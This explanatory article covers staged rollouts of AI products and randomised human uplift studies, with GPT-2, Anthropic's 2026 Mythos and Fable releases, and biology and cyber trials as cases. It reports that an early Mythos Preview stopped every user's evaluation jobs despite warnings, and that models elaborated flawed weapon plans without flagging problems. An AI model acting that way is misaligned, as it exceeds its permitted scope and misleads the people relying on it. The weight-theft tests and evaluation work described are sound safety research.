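# Human uplift studies in the staged rollout of general-purpose AI products

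## What are staged rollouts and human uplift studies?

A staged rollout releases a product to successively wider groups of users, and the developer can stop, change or reverse the release between steps. A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do, usually by giving the system to a randomly chosen group of participants and not to the rest. Both practices are older than general-purpose AI, the kind of model that can draft a contract, debug a program and answer a chemistry question. Staged rollouts come from software engineering, and uplift studies take their method from randomised trials in medicine and economics.

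### Releasing a product in steps

For ordinary software, *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) defines a rollout as the process of taking a new feature from no users to all users. A staged rollout does this in steps, with only a certain share of users having the feature at each step. Engineers control the share with a feature flag, a setting that turns a block of code on or off. If the feature causes an outage, they turn it off for everyone, ideally while few people have it.

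AI developers also worry that a product that works exactly as intended may still help someone break into a hospital's network. The steps of their rollouts therefore depend on who the users are as well as how many there are. The usual order is as follows, though many products skip a step.

| Step | Who has access | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Change the system or switch it off |
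| Vetted partners | Organisations or people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Revoke individual accounts, add safeguards |
| Limited public access | Some of the public, for example one country or a waiting list | Hold the numbers down or close the trial |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the terms | Change or withdraw the product, at some cost to customers who rely on it |
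| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Nothing about copies that people already hold |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and publishing them is the only step in the table that a developer cannot undo. Until then, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). This lets the developer update or shut down every instance, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). Theft can make the weights public early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its hosted release. Reversing the earlier steps also has limits, since closing an account does not erase what its owner has already learned or built.

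A developer can give different groups different access rights at the same time, so the steps of a staged rollout need not follow a single sequence. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) lists regulators, AI safety organisations and outside researchers among the groups that may hold access.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes the pauses between steps as time to watch for malicious users and research potential harms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, likewise gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, with developers expanding access based on monitoring after release. However, monitoring doesn't compare what users can do with and without the product. A developer's logs may show that a user asked for help with an intrusion and received it, but not whether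 the same user would have managed with a search engine.

### A worked example

An uplift study provides that comparison. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps people break into computer networks. It recruits 100 volunteers and gives them one day to break into a practice network. It randomly assigns 50 of them to the treatment arm, which has the model and internet search, and 50 to the control arm, which has only internet search. Ten people in the treatment arm succeed, compared with six in the control arm.

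The success rates are 10/50, or 20%, and 6/50, or 12%. Two figures express the gap:

- Risk difference: 20% − 12% = 8 percentage points.
- Risk ratio: 20% ÷ 12% ≈ 1.67.

(In epidemiology, "risk" means the chance of any outcome, good or bad.) The difference is more useful for estimating scale. If 1,000 similar people tried the task with the model, about 80 more of them would succeed than without it. The ratio expresses proportional change, which can look large when success is rare. A rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to two doubles the rate but adds only 0.1 percentage points. The same gap can therefore seem large or small depending on which figure is reported. In a trial with students, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that AI access raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points, which is also a 13% improvement on the control arm's average of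 56.3%.

Ideally, the developer would compare each volunteer's results with and without the model, but a person who has attacked the network once is no longer new to it. Instead, a computer randomly assigns volunteers to the two arms, regardless of their skill, motivation or other characteristics. This makes the arms similar on average, so the control arm's results can be used to estimate how the treatment arm would have done without the model. If volunteers chose their own arm, the most skilled might pick the AI, and they would have succeeded more often even without it.

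Random assignment balances the two arms only on average, so in a trial this small, chance alone can produce a gap between them. If the model had no effect and the same 16 people would have succeeded regardless, random assignment would still put ten or more of them in the treatment arm about one time in five. A 95% confidence interval, the conventional range of effects that fit the data, runs from roughly 6 percentage points in the control arm's favour to 22 in the model's. The developer could not conclude from this that the model helps attackers, but a gain of 20 points remains quite possible, so it could not conclude that the model is harmless either.

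### Access, use and averages

The 8-point figure is the effect of having access to the model, whether or not people used it. Statisticians call an analysis of this kind intention-to-treat: it keeps all participants in the arm to which the draw assigned them. As *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, people who ignore a tool dilute its measured effect. Suppose that only 40 of the 50 volunteers in the treatment arm opened the model, that the other ten gained nothing from having it, and that nobody in the control arm used AI. The whole effect then arose among 80% of the arm, and the effect of use is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 percentage points. (Comparing the 40 users directly with the control arm would be a mistake, because those 40 selected themselves.)

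*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both the effect of access and the effect of use, since they are useful for different purposes. A company deciding whether to buy an assistant for all its staff needs the effect of access, because some staff will never open it. The effect of use is more relevant for a determined attacker, who will presumably use whatever is available.

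Trials rarely have perfect compliance in either arm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm reported occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Across both arms, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted these 25 as not having completed the tasks, which kept the original random groups intact.

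An average can also hide the effect on the people who matter most. Suppose ten volunteers in each arm of the invented trial had worked in computer security, and seven of them succeeded with AI, compared with three without it. Among the 40 novices in each arm, three succeeded. The totals are still ten and six, and the average effect is still 8 points, but the model raised the success rate by 40 points for the skilled volunteers and not at all for the novices. This breakdown would reassure a developer that worried only about novices, but not one that worried about professionals.

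*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 participants. It found the opposite tendency on the easiest of three attacks, where AI access raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so the contrast may be due to chance. In the student trial, scores in the middle of the distribution rose, while those at the two ends hardly changed. A trial large enough to estimate an average effect may be far too small to estimate the effect on a few experts.

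Researchers judge such trials by several kinds of validity. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies and sorted their difficulties under three headings:

- Construct validity: the task, the AI access and the comparison represent what the researchers mean to study.
- Internal validity: within the trial, AI access and nothing else caused the difference between the arms.
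- External validity: the effect also holds for other people, settings and outcomes.

### How the method differs from other tests

Most AI evaluation involves no human participants. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks given to the model, usually graded automatically. It is cheap to repeat and useful for comparing models. But a high score does not show that people will perform better with the model's help, since they may ask it the wrong questions or fail to spot its errors. Benchmarks also lose their value once the leading models score near the top. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives this as one reason uplift studies are becoming more important, since they can use harder tasks that more closely match the real risk.

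Red-teaming uses people as testers, usually specialists who try to draw out a model's dangerous behaviour or break its safeguards. They may find a serious failure that no trial would reveal, but without a control arm they cannot measure how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Early work by the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, had this limitation. The institute and the security firm Trail of Bits had experts judge how well language models performed the separate tasks that make up a cyberattack. The institute concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks, and it acknowledged that the work included no baseline of human performance without AI.

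An A/B test comes closest in form to an uplift study, because it assigns users at random. *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of the literature, describes such tests as experiments on the users of live software, often to improve user experience or click rates. Both groups normally have the product, in different versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, for instance, describes trying a candidate model on a small number of users and looking at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a test can show which version people prefer, but not whether either version makes them better at their work than they would be with no AI. People may well prefer a version that helps them less. A developer could use the same setup for an uplift study by withholding the product from one group and measuring performance on a task.

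Choosing what to compare AI with can be difficult. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers had autocomplete and other aids long before AI coding assistants, so any estimate of uplift is relative to some earlier technology. The control arm in the invented example had internet search for this reason.

### The dispute over "uplift"

Organisations disagree about what "uplift" covers. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a guide from the American research organisation RAND, applies it to any increase in human performance that comes from AI access, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 account of its methods tied human uplift evaluations to "bad actors" and harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that Anthropic's usage also centres on weapons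 risks, and that OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, which is a different quantity. The phrase "no significant uplift" in a developer's report could therefore have any of these meanings.

*Principles and Guidelines* makes the deeper objection that "uplift" presumes an improvement. AI access may leave performance unchanged or make it worse, and researchers who expect a gain may design and report their studies accordingly. The paper proposes the name "AI evaluation RCT" (randomised controlled trial), along with a plain statement of the system, outcome, population and comparison. Paskov and colleagues concede that the established term is a "misnomer" but keep it because policy circles have settled on it.

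The dispute over scope matters less than it once did. RAND's own researchers, Aguirre and colleagues, called their trial of cyberattacks a human uplift study, and the UK institute commissioned it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) described uplift studies as measuring a user's ability relative to a "status quo", with no mention of bad actors. That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK. The objection about direction still stands, and the institute's 2024 account supports it: language models were wrong often enough that they might reduce a novice's abilities. "Uplift" is therefore best read as an increase or a decrease in ability, in harmful tasks or useful ones.

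### Why combine the two

A staged rollout divides people into those who have a product and those still waiting for it, which is most of what an uplift study needs. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies release in phases anyway, because they cannot supply everyone at once, and that researchers could use this to get experimental evidence at little extra cost. But the order of access has to be random, or at least unrelated to ability. Developers choose vetted partners for qualities that set them apart from the general public, so a simple comparison between the two groups would be misleading.

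A study can help the developer decide on the next step. If access to a model enables many more novices to break into the practice network, the developer can keep the model with vetted partners, or strengthen the safeguards and repeat the trial. If an assistant slows its users down, there is less reason to release it quickly to everyone. The same product may well produce both results, which is a reason to measure useful and harmful effects together. Evidence of harm is most useful before the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer cannot restrict access afterwards.

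Human uplift studies have limits. A trial covers only the tasks its designers chose, and finding no effect on one route to an attack does not rule out an effect on others. Developers cannot give the public dangerous tasks as part of a launch, so studies of harmful uplift need closed settings and harmless substitutes. Paskov and colleagues also warn that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years, during which the model and even the question may change. Staging eases this problem somewhat, because a trial can run while access is still narrow and needs to finish only before the stage that depends on its result.

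## How have AI products been released in stages, and what part did human studies play?

Human studies have accompanied staged releases since at least 2019, but they have rarely determined who gets access. OpenAI considered a survey of readers before it published the largest version of its language model GPT-2. Anthropic ran trials with biologists before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it kept that release small mainly because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Human studies had more influence two months later, when Anthropic decided how much its public Fable 5 model should help with biology.

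### GPT-2 came out in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the model in four sizes. The version released in February had 124 million parameters, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

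The stages in this schedule differed more in how capable the model was than in who could use it, since anyone could download each size as it came out. Larger models generally wrote more coherent text, so the company hoped to learn from the smaller ones before publishing the rest. In May it also released a collection of texts generated by all four sizes, so that others could train people and software to recognise machine-written text.

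Four outside organisations studied the model in the meantime. Some signed a non-commercial agreement to use it for research, and some received a secure interface for generating text. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the output, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could detect that output. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. Cornell University studied how people respond to disinformation written by a model.

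Researchers at Cornell ran the human study that bore most directly on the final release, asking people how credible they found texts from different sizes of GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it gave average scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, which anybody could already download, and OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to publish.

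It was sensible to use the survey in reasoning about the next step, but it was not an uplift study, because its participants read GPT-2's texts and did not use the model. The scores compare model sizes and don't show whether a propagandist would achieve more with GPT-2 than without it. OpenAI was originally concerned that the model could make disinformation campaigns cheaper, and credibility scores are weak evidence about cost. An uplift study might have given GPT-2 to half of a group of writers and counted how many credible articles each half produced in a day.

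Other evidence also favoured release. OpenAI had watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and it found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring would probably miss a state-sponsored group. Programmers and writers had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing code and correcting grammar. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and one group had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

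### A scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, later wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which places staged release on a scale of six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or look at outputs that the developer has picked | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
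| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the model themselves, though without some components, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain every component | BLOOM, GPT-J |

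Openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and research a system, but harder for the developer to control the risks. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer can also give access to everyone or only to selected users. Selecting users doesn't fully prevent others from gaining access, since an approved user can share a screen, a password or the model weights. Solaiman still considers it worthwhile because it makes sharing harder.

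Staged release differs from the other levels on the scale because it is a way of moving between them. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, started as a hosted product and gained API access seven months later. Solaiman advises developers to use the time between stages for monitoring and research and to guard against leaks. She notes that there is no standard interval, and that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The European code's advice to expand access based on monitoring doesn't specify an interval either.

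After GPT-2, large companies increasingly kept their most powerful models closed or limited access to them, among the systems that Solaiman tracked up to 2022. OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access without closing a system entirely, while Google and DeepMind most often kept theirs closed. Solaiman's scale gives each system a single level of access, but by 2026 a developer could offer the same weights to different users with different safeguards.

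### Mythos Preview went to staff first, then partners

Anthropic's 2026 releases are a well-documented case. On 7 April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable language model, but did not make it generally available. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's public report on its abilities and risks, describes a staged rollout that began inside the company.

Staff could previously use a new model as soon as it did well enough on tests during training. This time, early signs of the model's abilities led Anthropic to add a 24-hour review. During the review, Anthropic let only a small group test the model and kept it out of internal tools that let an AI run commands on company systems. The group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its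 own weights. The reviewers found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Research leaders then lifted the block, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

The review missed the worst problems. During internal use, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the model's training in response. It attributes the review's failure partly to a tradeoff in staged release, where a small test group limits both the damage a model can do and the range of situations it encounters. Internal use exposed the model to a wider range while access was still narrow.

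Anthropic also estimated useful uplift during the internal stage by asking its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average suited to multiples) of about four times. The survey recorded people's impressions and had no control arm, so it is weak evidence of the true effect. Anthropic still used it in formally judging the model against a threshold in its safety policy, which covers models that dramatically speed up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. The company argued that a fourfold gain in individual productivity would not double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. It estimated that the uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger to do so.

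In April, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations that maintain important software access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Automated classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block requests, so that defenders could do their work. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

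### Two biology trials before the release

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview helped people with tasks related to biological weapons. In the virology protocol trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in bioweapons or biodefence wrote instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They each had 16 hours within a three-day period. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

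| Group | Size | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not given in the text |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in a previous trial | 10 people | 5.6 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview did best among the human groups, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 critical failures as its threshold for notable capability, and the group's average was well above that. The company also points out that even a perfect protocol would leave difficult laboratory work to do.

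It is harder to say how much of this was uplift. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but its text doesn't give the internet-only group's average. The 2.3-failure gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 shows only the improvement from one model to another. The description of the trial doesn't mention random assignment. The control arm had only six people, so if one of them had made six more critical errors, the group's average would have risen by one point.

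The results for the older models are also a reason for some caution. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged one fewer critical failure than those with its successor, Opus 4.6. It seems unlikely that the newer model was less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and Anthropic acknowledges that differences in conditions may explain some of the gaps. Chance may also explain some.

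Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Five runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the model had extra tools when it worked alone. If the finding holds, the remaining errors came mostly from the model's limits, and a more skilled user of AI might not have avoided them.

In the catastrophic biology scenario trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan the creation and use of a catastrophic biological agent with the model's help. Independent experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one participant had produced a credible plan that drew heavily on the model's help and was distinguishable from what earlier models had made possible, but none did. Every plan had technical gaps, and the graders saw cases where the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem.

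Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but it describes no comparison group working without the model. The trial can therefore show that the participants failed to reach a high standard, but not how much the model helped them. The graders' estimates of the model's contribution are expert judgements, as are the ratings from Anthropic's red-teaming exercise, in which more than a dozen specialists rated the model's "uplift" on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which means the model gives help that saves an expert meaningful time.

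Both trials used an earlier snapshot of the model because studies with people take longer than automated tests. This snapshot lacked the model's usual refusals. Anthropic compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar.

### Cyber tests kept the release small

The biology results did not rule out a wider release. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could be far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic had difficulty determining whether Mythos Preview met CB-1, but it already had safeguards for models that might. It concluded that the model did not meet CB-2 and that the risk from new weapons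 would stay low even if the model became generally available.

Neither trial could have triggered a decision by itself. Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to decide which "AI Safety Level" a model's safeguards had to meet, and the company described individual tests as ruling a level in or out. One of its earlier system cards lists an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial", which was linked to the fourth level. The third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic now considers uplift trials alongside automated tests, red-teaming and outside assessments, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

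Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber abilities. With little human guidance, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases it wrote working attacks that exploited them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. Anthropic reports no cyber trial with human participants. The company chose the restriction to give defenders a head start, and states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which would have allowed a general release.

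A human trial may matter less when a model can carry out an attack by itself, because the user then needs little skill. But the simulated networks used to test the model alone lacked active defences, and the model failed to complete another simulation, of systems that run industrial equipment. These tests also could not show how much novices or professionals would gain from the model, which Aguirre and colleagues tried to measure in the cyber trial for the UK institute.

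### Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its next model to the public and to partners at the same time, in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 is for cyber defenders in Project Glasswing. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and certain other subjects, and the app passes these to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted. US export controls temporarily stopped access to Mythos 5.

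Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5 at launch, which let people in other fields have the model sooner. Human studies affected what users received in this case, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes three of these studies.

The first was a larger version of the scenario trial, with five teams of three. Each team had a PhD biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps of their plans, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. As before, Anthropic does not describe any team that worked without the model.

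A chemical weapons trial did have a control arm. Ten chemists with PhDs worked independently, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but gives no scores. With groups this small, even a wide gap can be due to chance. For example, if five of the ten chemists would have succeeded with or without the model, random assignment would put all five in the model group about one time in 12.

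The third study was a tabletop exercise with a beneficial goal. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

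Anthropic considered this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test. The result suggests the model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. However, every team had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with non-specialists, not people with and without AI. The non-specialists might have done well anyway, and the 72.5 days are an estimate, with no control arm to check it against. Two more teams of each kind, working without AI, would have made the result much more informative.

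Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Among the human studies, the tabletop exercise gave some evidence that the model met the threshold, but the weapons trials and red-teaming suggested otherwise, because the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to go along with flawed plans, even when it had detected the flaws itself. Anthropic still restricted biology in Fable 5 because it thought the model could help well-resourced experts develop new weapons. It also planned a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access.

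The threshold had changed by then. In April, CB-2 applied to any model that could "significantly help" capable groups to develop new weapons. Anthropic noted that this wording, read literally, already covered many models because they make such groups more productive in general. The June version applies to models that can replace scarce human experts. The tabletop exercise is better suited to testing this narrower criterion than the earlier trials were. The same study result can therefore count differently from one release to the next.

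Later models followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced a generally available model and a restricted one in September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another such pair on 9 November. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for life scientists and one for security teams. OpenAI has a cybersecurity version of its model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic includes in its comparison of test scores.

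Controlled comparisons became rarer in this period. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports red-teaming by experts and non-experts, automated tests and a second round of the tabletop exercise. The specialists scored slightly higher than the non-specialists, the reverse of the June result, though the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. With two specialist teams and three others, neither round was large enough to show which group does better. Nobody attempted the task without the model, which seven of nine participants believed would have been impossible.

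Expert ratings were not a dependable substitute for uplift trials. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That saves effort when a model is weaker than its predecessors. But Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model yet, and the human tests it reported for the model still had no control arm.

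## What have the largest uplift trials found?

The largest trials found that AI models from 2025 greatly helped novices answer written biology questions, but gave no statistically significant help in completing laboratory work or practice cyberattacks. The two biology trials used many of the same models, so the difference between their results comes more from the tasks, the participants and how the researchers measured success than from the models. The cyberattack result was out of date within months.

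### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The American research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with the physical work of making a virus. In the summer of 2025 it recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological sciences. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

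Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the control arm, which had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and read-only access to forums. The 77 people in the treatment arm also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. As the companies released newer models, such as GPT-5, the researchers added them.

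The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The instructions gave only a goal for each task, so participants had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms. Blinding the assessors kept their expectations from influencing the results.

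| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The risk difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the risk ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

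The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with AI. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and is easier to pass than a two-sided one. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their arm. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely. Still, the higher success rate and the shorter time both suggest that AI helped with this task.

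### Planned and unplanned analyses

Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data may pick one that happens to show an effect. To guard against this, Active Site registered its main outcome before participants began and a detailed statistical plan during the trial, before the analysts learned who was in which arm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, also reports analyses that were not in the plan.

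| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, main outcome | No significant difference |
| Each task separately | Planned | No significant difference |
| One halfway milestone per task | Planned | AI arm higher on three of four tasks, none significantly |
| Time to success | Planned | About six days shorter for growing cells |
| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Exploratory | AI arm ahead at 21 steps |
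| Pooled estimate across all tasks | Chosen afterwards | Risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

To compare progress within tasks, the researchers divided every task except pipetting into stages, such as starting work, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. More people reached each stage in the AI arm than in the other arm, except for the last stage of assembling DNA. Active Site's shorter summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

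The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so a few extra starters could put one arm ahead at nearly every step. The result is better read as evidence that AI helped people start a task and get partway through it.

The researchers turned to the pooled estimate because so few people had completed the harder tasks. It combines all five tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. It suggests that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind as a novice without it, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This is probably the best single guess at the size of the effect, since it uses the most data. But it is weaker evidence because the analysis was unplanned, and its interval includes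 both no effect and a reduction in success.

### A much larger effect on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were sets of biology questions, with a few long programming and design problems. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet.

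The trial had two parts. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English or psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to an arm, where they typically did one long problem.

Alternation lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability between people. But alternation is not random assignment, and these ten people supplied most of the answers, so the large number of questions makes the result look more broadly based than it is.

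Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning correct answers relative to incorrect ones. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so the odds rose from about 5:95 to at least 17:83. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, or about 12 percentage points. That is a large effect, although novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

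On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, so the comparison favors the novices.

AI gave no clear benefit on one benchmark, a long virology problem, where the average score was 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper removed the need for searching that AI makes easier. The instructions also omitted part of one question, so this result is hard to interpret.

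The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI averaged 25.3%. Novices may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers, since most tried to check what the models told them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that test online, so this result is weak evidence that novices improved on the models.

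### Why the two results differ

Participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models are unlikely to explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain all of it, because the two trials' intervals barely overlap. At a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, while Active Site's pooled interval is 0.74 to 2.62.

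The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes physical skill. Participants had to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye, skills that are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

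But physical skill can't be the whole explanation. Assembling DNA was the only task on which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, and it involved analysing DNA sequences on a computer. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control arm but didn't get the correct ones any faster.

The length of the work may also matter. Growing cells takes days of repeated care, and a single mistake can ruin the batch, whereas a written question needs only one answer. More time can also help, because participants were allowed unlimited attempts. AI seems to have helped most with the early stages, so in a longer trial the AI arm might have completed more tasks, but the control arm might equally have caught up.

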